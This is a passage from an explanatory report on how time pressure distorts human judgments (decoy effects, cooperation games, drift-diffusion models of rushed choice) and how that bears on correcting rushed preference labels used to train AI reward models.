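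In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld and colleagues had people steer a virtual car that was bound to hit one of two obstacles (objects, animals or humans). People's decisions became less consistent when they had very little time to choose, which is closer to attenuation than to a directional shift.

A developer correcting rushed moral judgments might need to adjust them by 21 points or not at all, depending on which study the rating task resembles. For some dilemmas, even Suter and Hertwig's results imply no correction.

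### Decoys that need time to work

Unhurried judgments have so far looked either better than hurried ones or much the same, but in experiments with decoys, having more time can strengthen a bias. A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another option look better. Suppose a shopper is torn between a faster laptop with a three-hour battery and a slower one with a four-hour battery. A third laptop is as fast as the first, but its battery lasts only two and a half hours. Nobody has a reason to buy the third laptop, yet its presence makes people choose the first one more often.

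Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, showed 164 students such sets of three products for two, four, six or eight seconds. The product details then disappeared and the students had to choose at once. Eight seconds was effectively unhurried, because people had taken about that long in an earlier test without a limit. Half of the students saw decoys like the third laptop, which are worse than one option on one feature and no better on the other. These decoys had no reliable effect at two seconds. They did from four seconds on, and each extra second widened the gap between the option the decoy favored and its competitor by about five percentage points.

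The other students saw decoys that made one option look like a reasonable compromise between two extremes. These decoys took longer to work and had no reliable effect until six seconds. Both results fit theories in which people gradually build up a preference by comparing the options one feature at a time, so that a deadline stops the process before the decoy has had its effect.

The rushed students also chose the pointless third option more often, 19 percent of the time with two seconds against 6 percent with eight. An attention check built on an obviously inferior option would therefore catch people who had too little time as well as people who weren't trying. The mistakes also suggest a simpler explanation for the missing decoy effect, which is that many of the rushed choices may have been random. If people picked the inferior option only when choosing at random, and random choices were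 spread evenly across the three options, then 57 percent of the two-second choices were random and 18 percent of the eight-second ones.

Pettibone tried to rule out randomness as the whole explanation by subtracting the decoy's share from the shares of the other two options. If choices were only more random under time pressure, the remaining choices would favor the target equally at every time limit, but they favored it more as time increased. This check is suggestive at best, because it required dropping people whose corrected shares were zero or negative, which left 58. The rushed choices were probably both noisier and less affected by the decoy.

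With even more time, the effect of a decoy can fade again. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, gave people a budget to buy a fixed amount of gasoline from one of several offers and let them keep the change. One offer was the cheapest per liter, but people had to work that out from the price and quantity. They had a reason to choose quickly and could revise their choice. In experiments with 111 and 198 people, decoys attracted many choices in the first few seconds, but within about twenty seconds this effect had disappeared in one experiment and shrunk by about two thirds in the other.

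The decoy effect persisted only when the two main offers were equally good. Pettibone had chosen products that people found about equally attractive, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that a decoy may have little effect after two seconds, a large one after eight, and either a large or a small one after twenty, depending on whether one option is better. If so, the corrections from a calibration sample would depend on how much time its "unhurried" raters had.

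These results may not carry over to chatbot answers. According to *The Limits of Attraction*, decoys work mainly when every feature is given as a number, and seldom when people can taste a drink or see a photo of a hotel room. Reading three complete answers is arguably closer to tasting a drink than to comparing numbers. Decoys are more of a concern if the rating form shows the three answers with numerical quality scores.

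### Whether to aim for the unhurried judgment

Correcting rushed labels toward unhurried ones makes sense only if the unhurried judgment is better. For factual questions it usually is. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate probabilities with limits of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. The first of their two experiments had 41 participants, but they excluded 15 whose answers were no more accurate on average than always saying 50 percent. With less time, the remaining participants were less accurate and gave estimates closer to 50 percent. A developer could treat this as attenuation and move the estimates back away from 50 percent.

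Two other errors did not shrink with more time. One occurs when an effect has more than one possible cause. Suppose a friend has a headache, and the only possible causes are flu and last night's drinking. With the probabilities that Kolvoort and colleagues used for this kind of problem, the chance of flu is 71 percent. If the friend turns out to have been drinking, it falls to 60 percent, because the drinking may explain the headache. People tend to lower their estimate too little or not at all, and this error was similar in size under each time limit, even though the unhurried answers were better overall.

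Questions of taste have no correct answer, but we can still check whether more time improved people's choices. A preference that flips between "keep 15" and "lose 45" responds to the wording, since the outcome is the same. By this standard, the unhurried choices in Roberts and colleagues' study were better than the rushed ones, although a 12-point gap between the wordings remained. With decoys, more time made choices worse, because a useless third laptop should not affect the choice between the first two, and in Pettibone's data it did so more as time increased. A developer who adjusted the two-second choices to match the eight-second ones would add about 30 percentage points of decoy effect.

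Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, dispute that the decoy effect is an error. People can only roughly estimate how good each option is. Seeing that one laptop clearly beats another gives them a little extra information, and in the researchers' model a chooser who uses it earns more on average than one who relies on rough estimates alone. If this is right, a larger decoy effect can be a sign that people have taken in more information about the options. The argument is stronger when options have a real value that people are unsure of, as gambles do, than when the choice is only a matter of taste.

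Thinking more can also make preferences worse in other ways. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked students to taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first had to analyze the reasons for their preferences agreed less with expert ratings than students who simply rated the jams. One explanation is that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. The experiment tested the effect of giving reasons, not of time limits, so it is more a warning about rating forms that require a written justification than an argument for short deadlines.

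Suter and Hertwig raised a similar worry about their own three-minute wait, since other research had found that conscious thinking can become less effective when people are forced to do it for an artificially long time. Another 34 students spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They said "no" to 31 percent of the high-conflict dilemmas, the same share as the students who had deliberated. So the extra time may matter even if people don't use it to deliberate, and asking raters to explain themselves might not have the same effect as giving them more time.

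An alternative is to aim for the judgment that a person no longer wants to change. Gaudeul and Crosetto discuss a proposal by Ferreira to treat such confirmed choices as a guide to what is good for people. They also discuss experiments in which people saw that their choices between lotteries contradicted basic principles of rational choice. Many then revised their choices to remove the contradiction, which suggests that the first choices had been mistakes by their own standards. A developer could apply this idea by showing raters their earlier labels and letting them revise them. Raters might leave a label alone because they are tired or want to look consistent, so an unchanged label is weaker evidence than a changed one.

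Questions of value are harder, because people may disagree about what counts as an improvement even after reflection. If a deadline does lead more people to refuse to sacrifice the lifeboat passenger, a consequentialist will say that haste distorted their judgment, while a deontologist may say that people with more time talked themselves out of a sound judgment. Measurements of response times, including Suter and Hertwig's data, can't be used to decide who is right. Correcting rushed answers toward unhurried ones would favor the consequentialist view, and developers who do this should say that it was a choice.

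A single preference label can combine questions of fact, taste and values. In the student-loan comparison, the interest calculation is right or wrong, the tone of the answer is a matter of taste, and whether to put security ahead of owning a house is partly a question of values. If raters switch from answer B to answer A when given more time, the label alone doesn't show which of these changed their minds. If raters scored accuracy, style and advice separately, the developer could correct the accuracy ratings with some confidence and leave the others unchanged until there is a reason to prefer the slower judgment.

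## A cooperation experiment whose result depended on who was excluded

People given a deadline may miss it, so researchers have to decide what to do with late answers. In one well-known line of research on cooperation, that decision largely determined the result.

### Ten seconds to decide how much to share

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) tested the idea that people cooperate by habit and become more selfish when they stop to think. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again and can return a favor or hold a grudge. In a single anonymous game they can do neither, and those with time to think may notice that keeping the money earns them more. If the idea is right, a deadline should make people more generous.

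In one of their experiments, students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received $4 and chose how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenters doubled the total and split it evenly among the four. If everyone contributed everything, each student left with $8. But each dollar returned only 50 cents to the student who contributed it, so a student could earn more by keeping the money. If one student kept the $4 and the other three contributed all of theirs, that student left with $10 and the others left with $6.

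Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. About half of the students with the deadline missed it. Rand, Greene and Nowak removed everyone who had broken either time rule, and found that the remaining rushed students gave about 58 percent of their money and the remaining delayed students gave about 42 percent.

In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013) objected that this result came from the removals. None of their five experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, showed the effect. In *Rand et al. reply*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013) reanalyzed their data and maintained that the effect was real. With everyone included, neither of the two disputed experiments showed a significant difference by itself, but the two combined did. Rand and his colleagues also cited an analysis of 15 studies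 and 6,910 decisions that again found more cooperation under time pressure.

### The replication by 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design. The laboratories committed in advance to a main analysis that kept all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they obeyed the time rule. Medical researchers call this intent-to-treat analysis.

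At Rand's suggestion, the screen now showed a timer. In the rushed condition it counted down from ten and stopped at zero, but the program still recorded late answers. Even with the timer, 65.9 percent of the rushed group answered after the limit, while only 7.5 percent of the delayed group answered too early.

The table shows how many percentage points more the rushed group contributed, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the comparisons that included everyone.

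| Who was included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 (−1.84 to 19.00) | −0.37 (−2.60 to 1.86) |
| Only people who obeyed the time rule | 15.31 | 10.37 |

With everyone included, the replication found practically no difference, and its interval rules out an increase of more than about two points. Results in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, no more variation than chance would produce. Most of the original effect reappeared when the analysis included only participants who followed the instructions.

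Other exclusions did not produce this result. Rand had argued that people who had played such games before, or who misunderstood the rules, could hide the effect. Excluding the experienced players gave a difference of −2.19 points, and excluding those who misunderstood gave −0.64.

In the Copenhagen laboratory, excluding participants for their speed reversed the result. With everyone included, the rushed group gave 53.5 percent on average and the delayed group 61.0 percent. The exclusion removed 65 of 107 people from the rushed group but only 9 of 109 from the delayed group. The averages were then 73.3 and 60.0 percent, so the rushed group went from giving 7.5 points less than the delayed group to giving 13.3 points more.

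### How removing slow people creates a difference

This can happen even if time pressure changes nobody's choice. Suppose half of all people are quick deciders who always give $3 of their $4, and half are slow deciders who always give $2. An experimenter randomly assigns 100 people to each condition, so each group gets about 50 of each kind.

| Condition | 50 quick deciders give | 50 slow deciders give | Average, everyone | Average after removals |
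|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second limit | $3 | $2 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Ten-second wait | $3 | $2 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The two groups' averages start out equal. The slow deciders in the first group then miss the time limit, and the experimenter removes them. Nobody drops out of the second group, because quick deciders can obey the rule by waiting. The experimenter is now comparing 50 quick deciders with a mixture of quick and slow ones, and this selection bias produces a difference of 50 cents, or 12.5 percent of the $4.

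The replication data look much like this. Combining the averages that Bouwmeester and colleagues report for each laboratory, weighted by the number of participants, gives these contributions:

| Condition | Answered within ten seconds | Took longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second limit | 69% (618 people) | 56% (1,186 people) |
| Ten-second wait | 72% (134 people) | 61% (1,658 people) |

People who answered quickly gave about 70 percent whether they were told to hurry or to wait, and slower people gave less under both instructions. Among participants who obeyed, those told to hurry gave 69 percent and those told to wait gave 61. (This gap is smaller than 10.37 points because Bouwmeester and colleagues calculated a difference within each laboratory before combining them.) The 134 people who answered early despite being told to wait are an unusual group, so the close match between their 72 percent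 and the 69 percent may be partly luck.

The people who decided quickly were not necessarily generous by instinct. As Krajbich and colleagues argued about response times in general, people decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. Most participants in this game gave more than half their money, so giving may have been the easier choice for many of them. In a game where keeping the money was more attractive, excluding slow people could produce a false effect in the opposite direction.

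### Whether a real effect could remain

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand wrote in a commentary on the replication that its results raised important questions about whether time pressure causes cooperation, but were consistent with either a real effect or selection bias. He then used further analyses to argue that the effect was real among people who obeyed the limit.

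He has a point in principle, because people who ignore an instruction reduce its measured effect. If nobody in the rushed group had hurried, the two groups would have given the same amount even if hurrying makes people more generous. Analysis by assigned condition measures the effect of imposing a time limit, which is not quite the same as the effect of deciding quickly.

We can estimate how much dilution there was. The share of people answering within ten seconds was 7.5 percent in the delayed group and 34.1 percent in the rushed group, a difference of 26.6 points. Suppose the instruction affected contributions only by getting those extra people to answer in time, and made nobody slower. The effect on them is then the overall difference divided by that share:

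$$\frac{-0.37}{0.341 - 0.075} \approx -1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Dividing the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives a range from −9.8 to 7.0. A moderate real effect is therefore possible, but 10.37 is outside the range. The true range is probably narrower, because many of the late people, such as those who contributed after 13 seconds, were still rushed by the countdown. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the rushed group took between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds on average, and the delayed group took between 22 and 34.

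Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that if the difference among obedient participants were real, the overall effect could be zero only if the deadline made the people who missed it less generous. If the deadline raised giving by about 10 points among the third of the group who met it, it would have to lower giving by about 5 points among the other two-thirds. It is hard to see why missing a deadline would make people think more carefully than being told to do so.

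Rand also argued that excluding participants who miss the time limit is justified if they resemble those who meet it on the characteristics researchers measured. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, reanalyzed one of his earlier datasets and found that the two groups did differ. Even if the groups had matched, they could still have differed in something nobody measured, such as how torn they felt about the decision.

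Later studies have not all agreed. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Isler, Maule and Starmer identified low compliance as one of two problems with the earlier evidence, and concluded that improved tests support Rand's hypothesis. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), found more cooperation when people relied on intuition. But among its experiments that used time pressure, the effect was 4.3 points when only compliant participants were counted and 1.3 points when everyone was included.

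Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including the experiments from the replication and from Isler and colleagues, and kept people who had not followed instructions. Contributions rose by 2.19 points across all ways of encouraging intuition. This result depended on six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which some participants may have taken as a hint to be nice. Without those six, the increase was 1 point and not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The increase under time pressure was about 0.6 points, also not significant. A clearly positive effect reappeared when the researchers included only participants who had followed instructions.

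Rand (2019) responded to an early version of these results in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, a further meta-analysis of 91 experiments. He argued that the results came from leaving out games in which players take turns, and that experiments with better compliance should show larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues found that adding those games made little difference, and that compliance had no clear relationship with effect size. By then Rand's analysis also included noncompliant participants.

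If the true effect is about one point, a single experiment would need around 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. The original effect of 15 points therefore probably came almost entirely from selection and chance.

### Time filters in preference data

A developer could make the same mistake when measuring how time pressure affects raters. Suppose it randomly gives some raters ten seconds per comparison and others as long as they like, then discards the late answers before comparing the two groups. The difference will partly reflect which raters can finish in ten seconds. Correcting the rest of the data by that difference will add an error. With the cooperation data, this procedure would have lowered every rushed contribution by about 10 points to correct for an effect that was close to zero.

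Selection bias can occur without a deadline. A filter that drops every label made in under ten seconds also removes labels on easy questions, such as the Canberra label. Suppose 300 of 500 labels on easy questions are that fast, but only 50 of 500 on hard questions. The filter leaves 200 easy labels and 450 hard ones, so the share of labels that are on easy questions falls from 50 percent to 31 percent.

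The filter also changes which raters count. Suppose half the labels come from fast readers, who choose the shorter answer 60 percent of the time, and half from slow readers, who choose it 40 percent of the time. Overall, the shorter answer is chosen half the time. If the filter removes half of the fast readers' labels and a tenth of the slow readers', that share falls to 47 percent, even though nobody was in a hurry or changed their mind. Similar problems arise when testing companies remove test-takers for guessing.

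Dropping labels by assigned condition avoids this problem if the assignment was random. A developer that had randomly given half its comparisons a ten-second limit could discard all of that half, including labels that arrived late and labels that seem good. The remaining comparisons would still represent the same mix of raters and questions. However, halving the number of labels makes standard errors about 41 percent larger. Careless labels from the unhurried half would also remain, so the developer would need another way to find them, such as attention checks.

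Random assignment of the time limit is essential. If only one vendor used the short limit, or only coding questions had it, discarding the rushed labels would remove that vendor's raters or most of the evidence about code. It may then be better to keep those labels and model them, for instance by estimating each rater's leaning separately from the effect of the limit.

If a platform closes each task at the deadline, researchers can't analyze the results by assigned condition, because the platform never records what the slow raters would have chosen. The replication's program avoided this by accepting answers after the countdown reached zero. A rating platform could do the same, at least for a random sample of tasks, and store the time limit and response time for each label.

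## Dividing money in a hurry: a model of rushed choice

The cooperation experiments compared the average contributions of two groups. A deadline can change most people's choices without changing the average if it makes some people more generous and others more selfish. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) reports a pattern like this when people divided money, and explains it with a drift-diffusion model in which people start out leaning toward one option. The same model shows when haste should only weaken a preference and when it can reverse one.

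### Evidence, boundaries and a starting point

Suppose a rater compares a long, tidy answer with a short, correct one. The drift-diffusion model treats the rater's deliberation as a running total of evidence. Evidence for the long answer moves the total up, and evidence for the short answer moves it down. The movement is partly random, but on average it goes toward the answer the rater prefers. The rater chooses the long answer if the total reaches an upper boundary first, and the short answer if it reaches a lower one first.

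The model has three main quantities:

- The drift, $v$, is the average movement of the total per second. It represents the difference in utility between the options, so it is positive if the rater prefers the long answer and negative if the rater prefers the short one.
- The boundaries are at $+a$ and $-a$. A larger $a$ means that the rater waits for more evidence.
- The starting point, $z$, is where the total begins. It is zero for a rater with no leaning, and above zero for one who tends to favor long answers before reading them.

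In symbols, the total $x$ changes over a very short time $dt$ by

$$dx = v\,dt + dW$$

where $dW$ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $dt$. Fixing the noise at one unit in this way sets the scale for everything else. Voss, Voss and Lerche (2015), in *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses*, note that some researchers use 0.1 instead, so estimates from different papers may need converting. A recorded response time also includes the time to take in the options and press a key, which the model adds as a separate constant.

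The probability of reaching the upper boundary first follows from a short argument. With this amount of noise, the average value of $e^{-2vx}$ stays constant as the total moves. It begins at $e^{-2vz}$. At the end it is $e^{-2va}$ if the total has reached the upper boundary, which has probability $P$, and $e^{2va}$ if it has reached the lower one. Setting the starting value equal to the average final value and solving for $P$ gives

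$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(a+z)}}{1 - e^{-4va}}$$

If the rater has no leaning, $z$ is zero. The denominator is then $(1 - e^{-2va})(1 + e^{-2va})$, and its first factor cancels the numerator:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}$$

The log-odds of choosing the long answer are therefore $2av$, as in a Bradley–Terry model with that score difference. A reward model trained on such choices learns the rater's preference multiplied by the rater's caution.

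### Lowering the boundaries

Researchers usually represent time pressure by moving the boundaries closer together. The table shows how this affects a rater who mildly prefers the short answer (a drift of −0.3).

| Boundary $a$ | Share choosing the long answer, no leaning ($z = 0$) | Share choosing the long answer, leaning toward it ($z = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 14% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 42% |
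| 0.6 | 41% | 78% |

Without a leaning, haste only weakens the preference for the short answer. The share choosing the long answer rises toward 50 percent but never passes it. With a leaning, the majority switches to the long answer when the boundary falls below about 1.2, even though the rater's drift still favors the short one. The total starts 0.4 above the middle in every row, which is a small part of the distance to a boundary at 3.0 but two-thirds of the distance to one at 0.6. Lowering the boundary from 1.5 to 0.6 also cuts the average decision time from 2.1 seconds to 0.2.

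If a deadline lowers every rater's boundary from 1.5 to 0.9, all score differences shrink to 60 percent of their unhurried size, which is fairly harmless because the shrinkage is uniform. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) likens the boundary to a "magnification lens" for differences in value. Random guessing shrinks clear preferences proportionally more than weak ones. If three labels in ten are coin tosses, a score difference of 1.8 shrinks to about 61 percent of its size, but a difference of 4 shrinks to 41 percent.

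Choices alone don't show whether a rater has a weak preference and high boundaries or a strong preference and low ones. A boundary of 1.5 with a drift of 0.6 gives a score difference of 1.8, and so does a boundary of 0.6 with a drift of 1.5. But the average decision time is 1.8 seconds in the first case and 0.3 seconds in the second, which is why methods such as the one in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) use both choices and times to estimate preferences.

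A simpler model can also produce a reversal, without using response times. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in utility divided by a noise term, plus a constant for the initial bias. Having less time to deliberate increases the noise but doesn't change the bias. Suppose that, for an unhurried rater's log-odds of choosing the long answer, the utility term is −2 and the bias is 0.7. The log-odds are then −1.3, so the rater chooses the long answer 21 percent of the time. If a deadline makes the noise four times as large, the log-odds become −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, and the share rises to 55 percent.

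Under extreme haste, the share choosing the long answer can't rise above 67 percent in the simpler model, which is what the bias alone would produce. In the drift-diffusion model, it approaches 100 percent as the boundary comes down to the starting point. If the share falls when raters get more time, the simpler model implies that they prefer the short answer. In the drift-diffusion model, the share can fall without any preference, because a leaning matters less when the boundaries are farther apart. With a drift of zero and a leaning of 0.4, raising the boundary from 0.6 to 1.5 lowers the share from 83 to 63 percent. A fall from above 50 percent to below it is stronger evidence of a preference, because if the drift and the leaning stay the same, it can happen only when the drift is toward the short answer.

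### Two hundred choices about money

Chen and Krajbich tested 102 people, 18 in Ohio and 84 in Konstanz, Germany. Each played 200 rounds of a small dictator game, in which one person chooses how to divide money and an anonymous partner has no say. In one round, the player could keep 95 and give the partner 18, or keep 85 and give the partner 21. Across the rounds, the generous option cost the player between 2 and 10 and gave the partner between 3 and 57 more.

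The first 50 rounds and the last 50 had no time limit. In between, the participants played 50 rounds with two seconds to choose and 50 in which they had to look at the options for ten seconds before choosing. Some played the fast rounds first and others the slow ones.

For each condition, the researchers estimated $\beta$, which measures how much a person disliked being better off than the partner. In their formula, the utility of an option is the player's own payoff minus $\beta$ times the gap between the two payoffs. In the example, the generous option costs the player 10 and narrows the gap from 77 to 64, so a player chooses it if $\beta$ is above 10/13, or about 0.77. In many other rounds, being generous cost much less.

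With two seconds to choose, people who were generous without a time limit became more generous (p = 0.024), and those who were selfish became more selfish (p = 0.041). The forced wait made selfish people less selfish (p = 0.004). It also seemed to make generous people slightly less generous, but that change could easily be chance (p = 0.167). Lower boundaries without a leaning would have moved both groups toward 50 percent.

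Chen and Krajbich looked for the leanings directly by fitting the drift-diffusion model to the 100 rounds without a time limit. They put the boundary for the generous option at zero and the one for the selfish option at the top, and expressed the starting point as a fraction of the distance between them. A starting point of 0.5 is neutral, and its value equals the probability of a selfish choice when the player finds the options equally good.

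The 56 people who had been more selfish under pressure than after the wait had an average starting point of 0.547, and the other 46 averaged 0.403. Individual estimates were less consistent, with the starting point on the expected side for 40 of the 56 and 30 of the 46. But the link between starting points and the effect of time pressure is good evidence for the explanation, because the starting points were estimated only from choices made without any time rule.

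These leanings are small, but haste would increase their effect. If a deadline halved the distance between the boundaries without changing the absolute size of each group's leaning, the share of selfish choices between equally good options would rise from 55 to 59 percent in the first group and fall from 40 to 31 percent in the second. The average over all 102 people would fall only from 48 to 46 percent. Individuals in the 21-laboratory cooperation experiment may therefore have changed even though the average effect was near zero. If haste moved people in opposite directions there too, contributions should have varied more in the rushed group than in the delayed one. Someone with the individual data could check this.

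Allowing for a leaning improved the model for 71 of the 102 people, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. Chen and Krajbich also fitted the model to half of the unhurried rounds and predicted the other half. With a leaning, the predicted share of selfish choices was off by an average of 6.3 and 6.9 percentage points per round for the two groups, compared with 7.2 and 8.2 without one. An ordinary logistic regression on the payoffs, which does not model deliberation, was off by 6.2 and 7.5 points. The drift-diffusion model therefore had little advantage over a much simpler method for predicting unhurried choices, and its main attraction is that it can explain the effect of the deadline.

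The experiment doesn't test every part of that explanation. The time rules distorted the response times too much for the researchers to fit the model to the rushed or delayed rounds. The assumption that pressure lowers the boundaries comes from earlier research.

### Rushed choices that still depended on the payoffs

Without a time limit, people chose faster when they had a stronger preference between the two options. The same was true with only two seconds to choose (p < 0.001). When people had to wait ten seconds before choosing, the relationship was weak (p = 0.086), probably because many had made up their minds before the wait ended.

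Hurried players' response times depended on how the payoffs compared, which is evidence against treating every rushed choice as pure intuition. If these players had acted on an automatic impulse to share or to keep the money, they would have taken about as long when generosity cost 10 and gave the partner 3 as when it cost 2 and gave the partner 57. At least some of them were therefore weighing the amounts. A minority of choices could still have been purely automatic, since the relationship is an average over thousands of rounds.

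A rushed label therefore probably still contains information about the two answers, which a developer would lose by discarding all rushed labels as "gut reactions". Keeping them makes sense if the developer can separate the evidence from the leaning.

### Inferring intuition from speed

A related mistake, which also arises with choices between immediate and later payments, is to call the faster of two kinds of choice intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who offers people excellent ales and cheap bourbons. Most choose ale, often quickly, so ale looks like the intuitive choice. If the researcher offered cheap ales and excellent bourbons instead, bourbon would look like the intuitive choice.

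They found the same problem in real choices about money. In a dictator game with 25 people making 70 choices each, selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones took 3.1, a statistically significant difference. But people chose the selfish option 64 percent of the time, and more of the choices strongly favored the selfish option than the generous one. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, whether a choice was selfish or generous had no detectable effect on how long it took (p = 0.38).

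They also repeated the public goods game from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. The 175 participants in the analysis played the original version, which had a return of 0.5, as well as one version with a lower return and one with a higher return. The researchers then compared the faster half of participants with the slower half in each version.

| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
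|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two are significant and go in opposite directions. Fast answers went with whichever option was more attractive. Someone who equated speed with intuition would conclude from the first row that people are selfish by instinct and from the last that they are generous by instinct, even though the same people produced both results.

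A leaning can also make one kind of choice faster. The rater with a drift of −0.3, a leaning of 0.4 and a boundary of 1.5 takes 1.7 seconds on average to choose the long answer and 2.4 to choose the short one, even though the evidence favors the short one. So if raters choose long answers quickly, they may be leaning toward length, or the long answers in that dataset may be better.

Krajbich and colleagues did not deny that such leanings exist, and they said their results did not directly address experiments that impose a deadline. In a reply, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) argue that the criticism applies to theories that label one answer intuitive and the other deliberate, but not to many other theories of intuition. Those other theories predict that people slow down when two considerations conflict, whichever answer they give.

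One experiment they cite asked people to judge a person's job. The description of Paul might suggest that he is a doctor, while the statistics for his group make it 99.5 percent likely that he is a nurse. People who gave the answer that fit the description took about five seconds longer when the statistics pointed the other way than when the two agreed. This use of response times is safer because the experimenter created the conflict and compared two versions of a question instead of people who gave different answers. Pennycook and colleagues accept that drift-diffusion models could also account for the slowing, so the result doesn't settle which kind of theory is right.

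### If a deadline changes what people look at

So far the deadline has changed only the boundaries, but it may also change which information people use, and therefore the drift. In the framing experiments, hurried people often looked at only one option. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* that something similar explains rushed choices about dividing money.

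In the experiment, 60 people accepted or rejected divisions of money that would replace an even split of $50 each. They had either 1.5 or 10 seconds for each decision, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With the short limit, people looked more at their own payoff than at their partner's during the first 0.3 seconds. With the long limit, this early preference was weaker and not statistically significant. People's generosity under the long limit did not predict how the short limit changed their choices (r = −0.10), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that haste magnifies people's usual tendencies.

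Teoh and colleagues then compared two models on choices they had not used for fitting. The first, a version of Chen and Krajbich's model, predicted how the short limit would change each person's generosity, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual changes (r = 0.22, not significant). A model that also took account of where people were looking did better (r = 0.48), and removing the leaning toward selfishness or generosity did not make its predictions worse. The second model should have had an advantage because it used each person's eye movements. But simulations showed that leaving out that information can make an effect of early attention look like a leaning.

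An online experiment with 200 people tested the cause more directly. In some rounds, participants had to uncover either their own payoff or the partner's before they could see the other. Under time pressure, they were more generous if they had to uncover the partner's first. With more time, the order made no reliable difference. (The researchers had excluded another 196 people under rules they set in advance, so the participants may not be typical.)

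The situation also affects what people look at first. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game, in which the partner can reject the result and leave both players with nothing. In the larger of their two studies, time pressure made dictators more likely to check their own payoff first and ultimatum players more likely to check their partner's. Players in that study also chose before looking at either payoff in 16 percent of hurried rounds, compared with 0.2 percent of rounds with more time. A leaning estimated on one rating task may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same raters and time limit.

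A change in attention could reverse the rater's usual choice between the long and short answers, even without a leaning. Suppose that reading both answers gives a drift of −0.3, but a hurried rater sees only the layout, which gives a drift of +0.3. With no leaning, the rater chooses the long answer 29 percent of the time when unhurried, at a boundary of 1.5, and 59 percent of the time when hurried, at a boundary of 0.6. Correcting for a leaning would not recover the unhurried preference, because the hurried rater never took in the evidence for the short answer.

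Response times can help tell the two causes apart. If raters have no leaning and the drift is fixed, they take equally long on average to choose either answer, while a leaning makes them choose the favored answer faster. This test works only on pairs of similar difficulty, for the reason Krajbich and colleagues gave. A developer could skip the test and assume that raters have no leaning, but Voss and colleagues warn that the fitted drift will then absorb any leaning there is. The reward model would then learn a habit of picking long answers as if it were a considered preference.

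Research on simpler tasks doesn't settle how haste affects the drift. *Vision for the blind* lists several studies in which instructions to hurry lowered the estimated drift as well as the boundaries. In a related model, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found lower boundaries but higher drift. In a color task described in *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination*, instructions to hurry did not affect the drift.

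### How many choices the model needs

Fitting the model to one person takes many choices. According to Voss and colleagues, about 50 can be enough for a simple version, and 200 usually give good accuracy. Estimating how much a person's drift and starting point vary from one choice to the next often takes more than 1,000 choices. If comparing two chatbot answers takes three minutes, 200 labels take each rater ten hours. A few bad labels can also badly distort the fit, since some fitting methods are very sensitive to unusually fast responses.

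Voss and colleagues also caution that the model suits only simple, single-stage decisions. Choosing between two pairs of payoffs plausibly qualifies. A rater who reads two 400-word answers about a student loan, checks the interest calculation and then weighs the advice goes through several stages, and the drift is unlikely to stay the same throughout. The choice formula also assumes that the boundaries stay fixed during a decision, but a rater who sees that time is running out may settle for less and less evidence. Chen and Krajbich's simulations with shrinking boundaries gave the same overall pattern, so this assumption matters more for the exact numbers than for the direction of the effect.

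Pooling labels from many raters means each rater can supply fewer, but it can hide leanings that differ between people. In Chen and Krajbich's experiment, the leanings of two groups nearly canceled out. Pooling works better for a leaning that most raters share, such as one toward longer answers or the answer on the left. A developer could estimate that leaning for the whole workforce by randomly assigning time limits and answer positions, without estimating a separate starting point for each rater.

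## Labelling images in a tenth of a second and correcting the errors

Fitting the drift-diffusion model takes many choices from each rater and may still not show what haste changed. Modeling is much easier if haste mainly delays answers by a predictable amount. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) built a labeling task around this idea in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They rushed workers, told them to expect mistakes, and calculated which image each late answer referred to.

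### A keypress for every dog

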